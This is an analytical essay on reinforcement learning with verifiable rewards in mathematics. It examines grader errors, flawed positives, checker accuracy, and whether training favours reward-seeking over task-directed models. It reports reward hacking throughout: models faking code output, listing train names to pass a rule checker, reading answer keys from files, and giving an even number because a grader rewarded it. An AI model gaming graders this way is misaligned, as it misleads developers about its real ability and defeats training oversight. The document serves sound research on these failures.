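# Mathematics and other checkable domains as a test of accurate grading in reinforcement learning

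## Training on checked answers, and why grader errors matter

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem, and the program assigns a reward based on whether the result matches a known answer. Training then makes the kind of attempt that earned reward more likely. Mathematics suits this method well because a solution often ends in a single number or expression that a program can compare with the known answer.

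The method is also relevant to a dispute about AI safety. Some researchers expect reinforcement learning to produce models that pursue reward, or the approval of whatever gives it, instead of the tasks their developers intended. A common explanation is that graders make mistakes. If a grader rewards wrong work, a model that tries to satisfy the grader can score higher than one that tries to do the task correctly. If that explanation is right, training on a subject with almost no grading mistakes should do little to encourage reward-seeking, and mathematics seems to be such a subject. Others suspect that models can come to pursue reward even when the grader never makes a mistake.

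### From attempts to an update

*Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for turning raw language models into usable assistants, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The usual method until then was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers people prefer and scores the first model's output. *Tulu 3* kept the training objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and zero otherwise.

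A language model might be asked to find the sum of the positive divisors of 28, which is 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14 + 28 = 56. The model picks its words partly at random, so its attempts will differ. Out of eight attempts, two might end in 56, five in 28 because they leave out the number itself, and one in 55 because of an addition error. The checker, the program that decides whether an answer is correct, compares only the final answers with the reference answer. It returns 1 for the two that match and 0 for the other six.

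Those verdicts still have to become an adjustment to the model. A widely used algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem and computes an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

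Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and $G$ is the number of attempts in the group. With two rewards of 1 and six of 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each rewarded attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58. The update makes the text of the two successful attempts more probable and that of the other six less probable. Two other terms in the algorithm limit how far a single update can move the model and how far the model can drift from a reference copy.

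The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every token (roughly, a word or piece of a word) in an attempt gets the same value. The update therefore can't isolate the step that made the difference. If a successful attempt contains a clever substitution, an irrelevant aside and a remark about how the answer will be scored, all three become more probable.

The size of the push depends on how rare success was. A single success in eight attempts gets about +2.65, while seven successes in eight get about +0.38 each. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. The textbook mentions a proposal to drop the standard deviation from the formula because it gives extra weight to problems on which nearly all attempts come out the same way. If a checker wrongly accepts one answer on a hard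 problem where every other attempt fails, that answer gets the strongest push the formula can give.

The grader's verdict is the only information about correctness that the update uses. Suppose the person who compiled the problem set made the common mistake and recorded 28 as the reference answer. Five wrong attempts now earn reward, and three attempts, including the two correct ones, do not. The five wrong attempts get about +0.77 each and the two correct ones get about −1.29 each, so training pushes the model fairly strongly away from the right answer.

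DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version that learned from rule-based rewards alone, for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million graded attempts. If the grader had erred once in a thousand verdicts, it would have given about 5,000 wrong rewards. Whatever its actual error rate was, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition with whole-number answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the training.

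### Hacking the reward and seeking it

Reward hacking means earning reward without doing the intended task. The term describes behaviour, so it applies whether or not the model computed anything about its reward. In RLVR, reward hacking usually exploits false positives, which are wrong outputs that the checker accepts. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) treat every false positive as a shortcut that the model can exploit.

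A reward-seeking model chooses its actions according to what it believes the grader rewards. The "grader" here is the whole process that produces the reward: the checker, the reference answers and any tests. This definition comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research. It applies whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. In one of the study's cases, a user asked a model still in training for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

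A task-directed model, by contrast, aims to solve the problem as set, not to produce what the grader will credit. Joe Carlsmith, in *Other models training might produce*, draws nearly the same line with an example of two engineers who design widgets. One tries to build good widgets of the required type, and the performance review happens to reward exactly those, while the other tries to get a good review. Carlsmith calls the first kind of model a "training saint" and defines it by what the training process actually rewards, so it coincides with the task-directed model only as long as the grader rewards the intended task. The two differ when the answer key lists 28, because the grader then rewards something other than the intended task.

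Hacking can happen without any reward-seeking. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums with several decimal terms, using a checker altered to accept any output containing the word "python". The models learned to write Python-like code and make up its numerical output, and their real accuracy fell to almost zero. The sample output in the paper reads like an ordinary attempt to do the sum with code, and it contains no reasoning about a checker. Training strengthened a habit that earned reward, which is enough to explain the result.

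A model can also seek reward without hacking. If the metadata in the odd-number case described a grader that rewards odd numbers, the same reasoning would lead the model to answer with a number such as 7, which is what the user asked for. Its answer alone would not distinguish it from a task-directed model. Højmark and colleagues therefore hold that neither reward-seeking nor hacking implies the other, though they think a model with sophisticated, generalised hacks is more likely than other models to be a broad reward-seeker.

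### The argument from grader errors

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris argue that reinforcement strengthens whatever patterns inside the model led to rewarded behaviour. Their example is a coding agent whose reward depends partly on passing tests, some of them faulty. An agent driven to pass only the correct tests will not earn the most reward, because one that also passed the faulty tests would score higher.

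The same applies to the divisor problem with the wrong answer key. A model that has learned that the key's compiler tends to leave a number out of its own divisors can write 28 and get the reward, while the task-directed model writes 56 and gets none. If such cases recur, training reinforces whatever led the first model to use what it knew about the grader.

In the notation of Egashira and colleagues, $V(x,y)$ is the verdict that the real checker gives to output $y$ on problem $x$, and $V^*(x,y)$ is the verdict a perfect checker would give. A task-directed model looks for a $y$ with $V^*(x,y)=1$, while a model that tracks the grader looks for a $y$ with $V(x,y)=1$. Training rewards both according to $V$, so the grader-tracking model can earn more reward than the task-directed one only on problems where $V$ and $V^*$ differ. How much more it can earn depends on how they differ.

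Suppose a task-directed model and a grader-tracking model can each solve the same 600 of 1,000 problems, and the checker accepts some easily produced wrong output on 100 of the 1,000, spread evenly over hard and easy. The grader-tracking model earns 40 extra rewards, all on problems that neither model can solve. On problems that both can solve, false positives give it no edge, since the right answer earns the same reward. This edge need not vanish as models improve, because a problem that the model always solves has no effect on the update, as the formula for the advantage shows. The model learns from problems where some attempts still fail, and there a false positive does bring extra reward. False negatives, correct outputs that the checker rejects, deprive a task-directed model of reward even on problems it has solved. A wrong reference answer can cause both kinds of error.

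The argument needs two more conditions. The errors have to be predictable from something the model can perceive, because a model gains nothing by tracking a grader whose mistakes are random. During training, the model also has to happen to try behaviour that exploits them. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without some hacks that would have earned reward, because they never tried them. Grader errors can therefore encourage both reward-seeking and blind habits like the "python" trick, and which of the two develops is a separate question.

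The forecaster Kokotajlo (2025) gives a more general form of the argument in *AI Goals Forecast*. If a capable model that understands its situation aims at anything other than reinforcement, it will sometimes score lower in training than it could have, and training will modify it until it aims at reinforcement. Kokotajlo's first counterargument is that this may not happen, because evaluation could be accurate enough that following the developers' instructions never conflicts with earning reward. Kokotajlo gave a 50% probability that reward or reinforcement would feature prominently among the goals of a hypothetical advanced AI system, while two fellow forecasters gave 5% and 20%.

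Now suppose the grader is perfect, so that $V = V^*$ everywhere. Every output that earns reward is then correct, and a task-directed model of equal ability could have produced it, so a reward-seeking model gains nothing from exploiting errors. An accurate grader therefore removes one reason for training to prefer reward-seeking, but it gives training no reason to prefer the task-directed model. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) makes the corresponding point about measurement, that both kinds of model behave alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. If training still favoured one kind, the cause would have to be something other than grader errors, perhaps the habits a model brings from its earlier training, or some advantage that thinking about reward gives in finding correct answers.

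Whether training produces a task-directed model or a reward-seeking one matters because the model's later work may have no grader, or a different one. A task-directed model still has the same aim there. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model could go wrong in such settings even if every reward it received was accurate.

### Mathematics as the nearest real case

No large training run has a perfect grader, so the tie is somewhat idealised. Mathematics is the obvious place to look for an approximation, and some descriptions of RLVR come close to saying that its grader is already perfect. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) states that tying reward to ground truth "effectively eliminates the risk of reward hacking", though it later warns of solutions that pass verification and fail to generalise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to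 Agentic AI* (2026) says that the method has no reward model error and can fail in only one way, which is that outputs pass the check without being correct. The argument from grader errors depends on that same failure.

Practical experience supports the claim that checked answers are harder to exploit than a learned reward model's scores. DeepSeek decided against neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training. For mathematics, it had the model put its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a rule-based program could find it and compare it with the correct answer.

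Mathematics should also come closer to perfect grading than programming, the other main subject of RLVR. A test suite tries a program on only some inputs and, as Egashira and colleagues note, rarely covers everything the program should do. A final answer in mathematics is one value, and the checker compares all of it. Mathematical checkers still make mistakes. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports weaknesses in both rule-based checkers and language models used as checkers.

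This raises the questions of how close mathematics grading comes to being perfect, given that most checkers grade only the final answer and not the reasoning, and what training on mathematics has shown about whether models learn to seek reward when they can gain little or nothing from a grader's mistakes. The second question is hard to answer because developers seldom train a large model on mathematics alone. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, was also trained on coding and logic problems in the same run, so if a model like it turns out to seek reward, the coding problems may be the cause.

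## What counts as accurate grading when only the answer is checked

A mathematics grader can be called accurate in several senses. The least demanding is that the answer key is correct, for example that it lists 56 as the sum of the divisors of 28. Another is that the checker compares answers with the key correctly, accepting 56 in any reasonable notation and rejecting 55. A grader can meet both standards and still reward a model that reached 56 through invalid reasoning, so a stricter sense is that it rewards only answers backed by sound reasoning. The most demanding is that it rewards only what the developer wanted, which may or may not include sound reasoning and may exclude some methods that involve no mistake, such as looking the answer up.

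*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checker errors and notes that the intended reward is "already a choice". Researchers usually take it to be the correctness of the final answer. A developer who also wants valid reasoning has to count a right answer with flawed steps as a false positive. The perfect verdict $V^*$ therefore depends on what the developer wants to reward.

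Grading in mathematics looks much more accurate if only the final answer has to be right than if the reasoning must also be sound. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted were right. But for some models, at least a quarter of right answers rest on flawed reasoning. Researchers call a solution with a right answer and flawed reasoning a flawed positive.

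### Outputs the model has not produced yet

A checker can be accurate on everything a model writes today and fail on what the model learns to write later. Developers usually test a checker on a fixed set of outputs, but training keeps changing what the model writes. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that works without a reference answer. The share of wrong answers it correctly rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing the answers got stronger. The checker that accepted any output containing "python" would have seemed accurate on a model that never wrote the word. So for the argument from grader errors, a grader counts as accurate only if it is right about every output the model could learn to produce.

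*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) makes this condition precise with an earlier definition. A reward is hackable if one possible version of a model would earn more reward than another while doing worse at the real task, even if training has not yet produced either version. A single wrong output that the checker accepts is enough to make the reward hackable, provided that some possible version of the model would produce it reliably.

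Developers can look for such outputs before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the checker, or feeding it many unusual inputs to see what it accepts. If fuzzing finds no errors, that shows only that the checker handled the tested inputs correctly. For a few kinds of problem, a developer could test every possible answer, such as the 1,000 possible AIME answers from 0 to 999. This would show whether the program compares answers correctly, but not whether it always finds the intended answer in the model's text. It also wouldn't check the reasoning, which can take any form.

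Training will not reveal errors that the developer missed. Moya and colleagues prove this for a checker that accepts every correct output. The checker gives the same verdicts whether everything it accepts is correct or some of it is wrong, so the attempts, rewards and updates follow the same probabilities in both cases. A monitoring program that sees only those can't tell the cases apart. The proof holds however accepted outputs are divided into good and bad, including by whether their reasoning is sound. A developer watching the reward rise therefore can't tell a run in which no right answers have flawed reasoning from one in which a third of them do. A person or another model has to read the solutions, unless they are formal proofs, in which a program can check every step.

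### Which mistakes pay a reward-seeking model

Grading mistakes differ a good deal in how far they favour a reward-seeking model over a task-directed one.

Suppose a problem has the answer 1/3 and a model writes 0.333. If the problem requires three decimal places, the model is right, and a checker that accepts only 1/3 produces a false negative. If the problem requires the exact value, the model is off by 1/3000, and a checker with a loose numerical tolerance produces a false positive. The loose checker gives a reward-seeking model an advantage on problems it can approximate but not solve exactly, because it can submit the approximation while a task-directed model keeps looking for the exact value. The strict checker favours a model that knows which notation the checker accepts, but a task-directed model can easily use that notation if the prompt states it.

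The answer key that lists 28 instead of 56 separates the two models more sharply. The checker compares answers to the key correctly, but it rewards only a model that predicts the key's mistake. Even so, training on such a key need not produce a reward-seeker. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* mentions in a footnote that a model that loses reward for refusing to exploit a faulty test may instead come to believe that the developers wanted it to exploit the test. In the divisor problem, the model might conclude that "divisors" means divisors smaller than the number itself, and answer 28 while still trying to solve the problem as it understands it.

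A lucky guess earns reward even when the answer key and the comparison are both correct. On an AIME problem, a random whole number from 0 to 999 is right once in a thousand tries. A reward-seeking model that is stuck will always guess, since a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank one, whereas a task-directed model might admit that it could not solve the problem. Random guesses on 400 unsolved problems would earn a total of 0.4 rewards on average, so the reward barely separates the two models unless the guesses are much better than random.

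Errors can also cancel. A model adding up the divisors of 28 might leave out 2, so that the remaining five add up to 54, and then make an addition error that brings the total to 56, the correct answer. The grader gives full reward, and the update strengthens both errors. But neither kind of model can rely on this, because the same two errors would give a wrong answer on most other problems. A model that tracks the grader therefore has nothing to gain from making them.

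An answer read from a file causes the most trouble for the idea of an accurate grader. Suppose the model can run commands and finds the answer key on the computer it is using. Its final answer is right, the checker's comparison is right, and even the reasoning ("the key lists 56, so the answer is 56") is sound in its way. A checker that looked only at answers could have no false positives here and would still reward a model that opens the file more than one that works the problem out. Gupta and Joshi name four places where errors enter a grader: the reference answers, the step that extracts and normalises the model's answer, the checker itself, and any access that lets the model alter the checker or its surroundings. Reading the key alters nothing and the verdict is correct, so an audit that looked only for wrong verdicts would miss it. The problem arises only when the model has tools that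 let it open files.

An accurate grader can mean one that never accepts a wrong answer or one that gives a reward-seeking model no advantage, and a grader can meet the first definition without meeting the second.

### How often right answers rest on flawed reasoning

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, call a solution a flawed positive if its final answer matches the reference but at least one step is logically invalid. They collected solutions with correct final answers from three models on a large set of mathematics problems and had another language model, Qwen3-32B, look for invalid steps. It found them in 20% to 40% of the solutions.

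They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a fairly small model built for mathematics, on the same set. Its accuracy rose steadily, but flawed positives stayed close to 30% of its right answers throughout, so their number grew. Ding and colleagues conclude that it is hard to move the model from unreliable reasoning to genuine problem-solving through training.

That may be too pessimistic. In a separate analysis, they sorted problems by how often a model got them right, and flawed positives were most common on the problems it rarely got right. As a model improves, it starts to get harder problems right, and these add new flawed positives. So the overall share could stay at 30% even if the reasoning on each problem were getting better.

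In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) got a similar figure with a different judge. They took 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and asked Anthropic's Claude to examine the ones with right answers. Claude found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of them. One example is a puzzle about four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, one of which is counterfeit. The solver has to find the smallest number of weighings that will identify the counterfeit. The model correctly answers 2, but it begins by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. Those two sides would not balance even if all the coins were genuine, so the model's deductions from the result are worthless.

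Both figures depend on a language model's judgment of which steps are invalid. Ding and colleagues tested a range of judges on solutions with known labels, and many were too critical. They caught most of the real flaws but also flagged things like unsimplified fractions. Stronger judges did better. Two different judges gave similar figures for the same model family, which is reassuring, but they may make some of the same mistakes. I would not read much into the difference between 26% and 30%.

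Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, rewarding it only for right answers. Four human annotators then examined solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning and sorted the flaws into six types.

| Type of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero; x turns out to be 2 | 34 |
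| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserts the rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the correct x = 1003 after a confused passage, with no derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

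These flaws differ greatly in seriousness. A competition marker might forgive the missing check on x, while the miracle step suggests that the written reasoning had little to do with the answer.

Mang and colleagues tested that suspicion by making the model answer with no reasoning at all and listing its 64 most probable answers. The list included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. Sixty-four different random guesses at an AIME answer would include the right one 6.4% of the time. The list included the right answer for 83% of problems where the model had produced a miracle step, and for 63% of problems with other kinds of flaw. The most likely explanation, which Mang and colleagues favour, is that the model had seen many of these problems and their answers in its earlier training, but they call the evidence correlational. Whatever the cause, a stuck model's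 guess can have a much better than one in a thousand chance of being right, so lucky guesses are a more serious problem than they first appear.

Larger models also produce flawed positives, though less is known about how often. Mang and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on 32 problems, chosen because every right answer the small model gave to them was a flawed positive. They counted 4 flawed positives in 29 solutions by GPT-5 and 12 in 25 by the smaller o4-mini. Choosing the problems that way raises the rates, and both models date from 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to how often current models produce flawed positives on ordinary problems.

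### The argument that answer-only reward still favours sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that checking only the answer is enough to improve the reasoning. Their argument needs one main assumption, which they call the Logic Prior. Sound reasoning must lead to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does:

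$$P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{sound}) = \alpha \;>\; \beta = P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{unsound})$$

They prove that, if this holds and the group of attempts is large and contains both successes and failures, the expected advantage is positive for a sound attempt and negative for an unsound one. The update therefore makes sound reasoning more likely.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem, half of them sound. Sound attempts reach the right answer with probability α = 0.9 and unsound ones with probability β = 0.2, so 45 of the 50 sound attempts and 10 of the 50 unsound ones are marked right. The mean reward is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.497, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +0.90 and each wrong answer about −1.11. The average advantage is about +0.70 for sound attempts and −0.70 for unsound ones. Although the grader checks only the answer,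 unsound attempts get a lower average advantage because they produce wrong answers more often.

However, the 10 flawed positives get the same +0.90 as the 45 sound solutions. Suppose, as a crude simplification, that training makes every rewarded attempt more likely in the same proportion. Both kinds of solution then become more common until the model always gets the answer right, with 10/55, or about 18%, of its solutions still flawed. At that point the updates from this problem stop. Sound reasoning has become much more common, as the theorem predicts, but the share of flawed positives among right answers has not changed.

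Real models do not follow this simplification exactly, because an update that strengthens one attempt also changes the probability of similar attempts. Moya and colleagues work out when accepted errors become more common relative to correct outputs, and their analysis applies equally to flawed and sound solutions. One effect always increases the share of flawed solutions, and it gets stronger as that share grows. The other can increase or decrease the share, depending on whether the changes that make sound solutions more likely than rejected ones also raise the probability of flawed solutions, and raise it more.

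Wen and colleagues' own measurements look rather like the simplified picture. They repeated a published training recipe on a model with 32 billion parameters and used a smaller model to judge the reasoning. On training problems that the model had learned to answer correctly nearly every time, the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose during training, but its median was only about 0.7 after 400 steps. They acknowledge that answer-only reward may be unable to remove the remaining unsound reasoning, since those problems no longer produce any update. The unsound share of about 0.3 is close to the 30% that Ding and colleagues found, although the two studies used different models and judges.

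Wen and colleagues have better evidence on problems that the model did not train on. Earlier work had found that an untrained model, given enough attempts per problem, solves as many problems as the trained one, which suggested that training adds no new ability. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the untrained model's late successes were guesses. When they counted an attempt as a success only if its reasoning was also correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The difference was smaller on two easier benchmarks and absent on a third, which contains many physics problems.

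A formula in *Beyond Correctness* supports the same conclusion, though Ye and colleagues use it to make the opposite point. Let $s$ be the probability that the model reasons validly, assume that valid reasoning always gives the right answer, and let invalid reasoning give it with a small probability $\varepsilon$. The expected reward is then about

$$s + \varepsilon(1-s) = (1-\varepsilon)\,s + \varepsilon$$

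The term $\varepsilon(1-s)$ is reward for luck, and Ye and colleagues call exploiting it "outcome reward hacking". If $\varepsilon$ stays fixed, the reward is highest when $s = 1$, meaning all the reasoning is valid. But training can also raise $\varepsilon$ by making the model better at recalling or guessing answers.

Reading the answer from a file is the extreme case because it works every time, while honest derivation might succeed on only 60% of problems. The method the developer did not want would then have the higher success rate. This reverses the inequality in the Logic Prior, so by the same reasoning training favours reading the file. Wen and colleagues themselves warn that the assumption can fail, though their concern is that a model may have biases or false knowledge from its earlier training that happen to produce right answers.

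Other results are less encouraging. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by cutting the reasoning short at different points and checking whether the answer stayed the same. They ran this test on 40 kinds of automatically generated puzzle, some of them mathematical, before and after training a 3-billion-parameter model with answer-only reward. After training, the reasoning mattered less on 19 of the 40, and on 17 a second model was less able to reach a clear answer from the reasoning alone. The reasoning reliably became more important only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. On many of the others, the model seems not to have needed written reasoning at all, since training it to answer directly worked about as well.

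Yu and colleagues measure whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning, not whether the reasoning is sound. Even a flawless derivation may have no effect on the answer if the model had settled on it beforehand. Their result still weakens one step in Wen and colleagues' argument. If the answer does not depend on the reasoning, sound reasoning should not lead to a correct answer more often than unsound reasoning, and α and β should be about equal. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) similarly reports that, on problems that combine text and images, answer-only reward raised accuracy but left unchanged the rate of right answers that the model's reasoning supported. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that such training changes the model's final outputs without changing how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

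Rewarding only the final answer seems to favour sound reasoning when a problem is hard enough to require it and the answer is hard to get any other way. Competition problems that the model has never seen fit that description fairly well, unlike easy puzzles and memorised problems.

### Lists in place of rules

A checker can also be exact about what it tests and still fail to test whether the model did the task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) shows this with logic puzzles about trains. The model gets a description of several trains and their cars, with each train labeled eastbound or westbound. It has to state a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

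Because a correct rule can take many forms, the usual checker applies the model's answer to the trains instead of comparing it with a reference, and accepts it if every label is right. A model can pass this test without a rule by writing that train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on. Some answers made such a list look like a rule by saying that a train is eastbound if it contains any of several specific cars, identified by name rather than by colour or shape.

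The stricter checker renames every train and car, leaves colours and other attributes unchanged, and tests the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of names fails because the names no longer exist. Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the usual test but fails the stricter one.

Out of 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 took the shortcut 4 times and the much smaller GPT-5 nano took it 368 times. GPT-5 mini, which is between them in size, took it 83 times at high reasoning effort, 32 times at medium effort and never at low effort. Models without RLVR, such as GPT-4o, never took it. This comparison is suggestive at best, because OpenAI has not published how it trained these models and Helff and colleagues had to presume which ones went through RLVR. A comparison of two open models is cleaner. Olmo 3, with 32 billion parameters, took no shortcuts, while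 Olmo 3.1, which had the same training but more RLVR, took 13.

The best evidence comes from an experiment by Helff and colleagues. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with the usual checker and one with the stricter checker, and kept everything else the same. They then scored both copies with both checkers. For the copy trained with the usual checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the usual checker's score kept rising while the stricter checker's levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. For the copy trained with the stricter checker, the two scores stayed together throughout. The usual checker's false positives therefore caused the shortcut, at least in a model of this size and on this one family of puzzles.

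The second run does not show that the stricter checker would accurately grade everything a model could learn to write. For example, an answer could describe each eastbound train by its unique combination of cars and join the descriptions with "or". The answer would still be correct if the trains were renamed, but it would be no more a general rule than a list of names. Both checkers would accept it, so the gap between their scores would stay at zero.

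### Is a flawed positive a grader error?

Listing the trains is clearly a wrong answer, because the task was to give a rule. The task in mathematics is usually to give a number, and a flawed positive gives the right one, so it is debatable whether the grader is wrong to reward it.

Those who think a grader errs when it rewards a flawed positive, a solution that reaches the right answer through invalid steps, can point to the reason for training on mathematics. Developers already know the answers to the training problems. They want the model to learn reasoning that will work on problems without a known answer, and invalid steps will not. Ye and colleagues and Mang and colleagues both describe the reward for flawed positives as a form of reward hacking. Some experiments support their view. When Ding and colleagues gave flawed positives the same reward as wrong answers, the model improved more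 slowly at first but ended with a higher score on the 2024 AIME. When Mang and colleagues replaced the answer-only reward with one that scored the whole solution against a list of criteria, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. If rewarding flawed positives makes a model worse at getting new answers right, even a developer who cares only about answers has reason to avoid it.

The opposing argument is that the grader did what the task called for. The AIME itself marks only the final answer. People regularly reach correct results through rough work, untested assumptions and harmless slips, and few would call that cheating. Judges also disagree about what counts as a flaw, and a grader that penalized every unsimplified fraction would err by being too strict. Flawed positives also seem to help early in training. Ding and colleagues describe them as stepping stones that let a weak model make progress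 before it can produce a fully correct solution.

I think it is better to count false positives separately from flawed solutions that reach the right answer. A mathematics grader can have almost no false positives and still reward many of these solutions. If we counted them together, we couldn't tell whether a model had exploited a wrong verdict or had merely been careless on the way to a right answer. We would also be suggesting that mathematics gives reward-seeking models a large advantage, which the figures above do not establish.

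A model can produce most flawed positives without thinking about the grader. If it follows a muddled derivation with an answer recalled from earlier training, it gets the reward whether it is aiming at the grader's approval, at the right number, or at nothing in particular. The same is true when its errors cancel, or when it divides by x without checking and the division happens to be safe. In each case training strengthens a sloppy method, and any model that uses the method benefits equally.

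Overgeneralisation is a more plausible way for flawed positives to favour reward-seeking. A model that knows the grader ignores the reasoning can test three cases, assert the pattern and stop. A task-directed model that believes it must justify its answer will use its limited space on a proof, and may run out before it gives an answer. Knowing how the grader works is then an advantage, but it stops being one if the task-directed model reads the problem as a request for a number, because testing small cases is a reasonable way for it to find that number too.

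Testing whether a model reasons more carefully when it believes a grader will read its reasoning could help tell the two apart, which counting flawed positives can't do. Helff and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their test, which can't distinguish a model that reasoned its way to listing the trains from one that had picked up the habit. GPT-5 mini went from no shortcuts to 83 as reasoning effort increased. That fits a model that looks for another way to pass once it has failed to find a rule, but it would also fit a habit that appears only in long attempts at hard problems.

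## How often mathematical answer checkers are wrong

Even when a grader scores only the final answer, its checker or its answer key can be wrong. Researchers have measured checker errors fairly well, but answer-key errors much less systematically.

### From a solution to a verdict

A model's solution may run to thousands of words, but the checker needs a single expression from it. Developers therefore ask models to put the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a command from LaTeX, the code most mathematicians use to typeset formulas. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical extraction rule, which takes the contents of the last box. A model that correctly finds 56 may get no credit if it leaves out the box, or if it boxes 56 and then, while checking its work, boxes the 28 it started from. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that answer extraction alone can change a model's score on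 MATH, a widely used set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

Next, the checker normalises the extracted text, which means removing differences that have no mathematical meaning. It may delete spaces, or turn `\dfrac{1}{2}` into `\frac{1}{2}`, since the two commands print the same fraction at different sizes. Someone has to write a rule for each difference, and where a rule is missing, the checker treats two equivalent answers as different.

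The last step is to compare the model's answer with the answer key. The simplest checkers compare the two texts character by character. Others convert both to numbers and accept the answer if the numbers are close enough, or use a computer algebra program to test whether two expressions are equal. *From Accuracy to Robustness* gives two examples of right answers that rule-based checkers rejected. In one, the problem is to count the points where the diagonals of an n-sided polygon cross. The key has the binomial coefficient $C_n^4$ and the model wrote $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$, which is the same quantity written out. In the other, the key gives an angle as π/4 and the model wrote 45°. *rStar2-Agent* (2025), a report on training a mathematics model, notes that common checkers have trouble matching (a+b)(b+c)(c+a) with (a+c)(c+b)(b+a), which is the same product with its terms reordered.

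A rule-based checker accepts an answer only if one of its rules matches it to the answer key. If no rule applies, or if the algebra program crashes or runs out of time, the answer usually gets no credit. Gaps in the rules therefore cause false negatives. False positives occur only when a rule is too loose, for example because it allows a wide numerical tolerance.

### Tests on answers that models wrote

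*From Accuracy to Robustness* tests three popular rule-based checkers on 8,000 labelled answers. The researchers took 1,000 problems from each of four datasets used for reinforcement learning, had several models answer them, and had GPT-4o decide whether each answer matched the answer key. Two human annotators judged 1,000 of the same answers and agreed with GPT-4o nearly every time.

The results use two measures. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the checker accepts. On answers from a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, precision was above 99% almost everywhere. The lowest value was 98.8%, for the Hugging Face checker on the Skywork-OR1 dataset. Recall was clearly lower:

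| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The paper's headline recall of 86% is the average for the Verl checker, which mainly compares text. The other two checkers can interpret LaTeX, and they reject about half as many correct answers.

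If a checker with recall 0.86 and precision 0.99 grades 1,000 answers, 600 of them right, it accepts 516 of the right answers and rejects the other 84. Since 99% of the answers it accepts are right, it accepts 516/0.99, or about 521, in total, and about 5 of those are wrong. It therefore rejects about 16 right answers for every wrong one it accepts.

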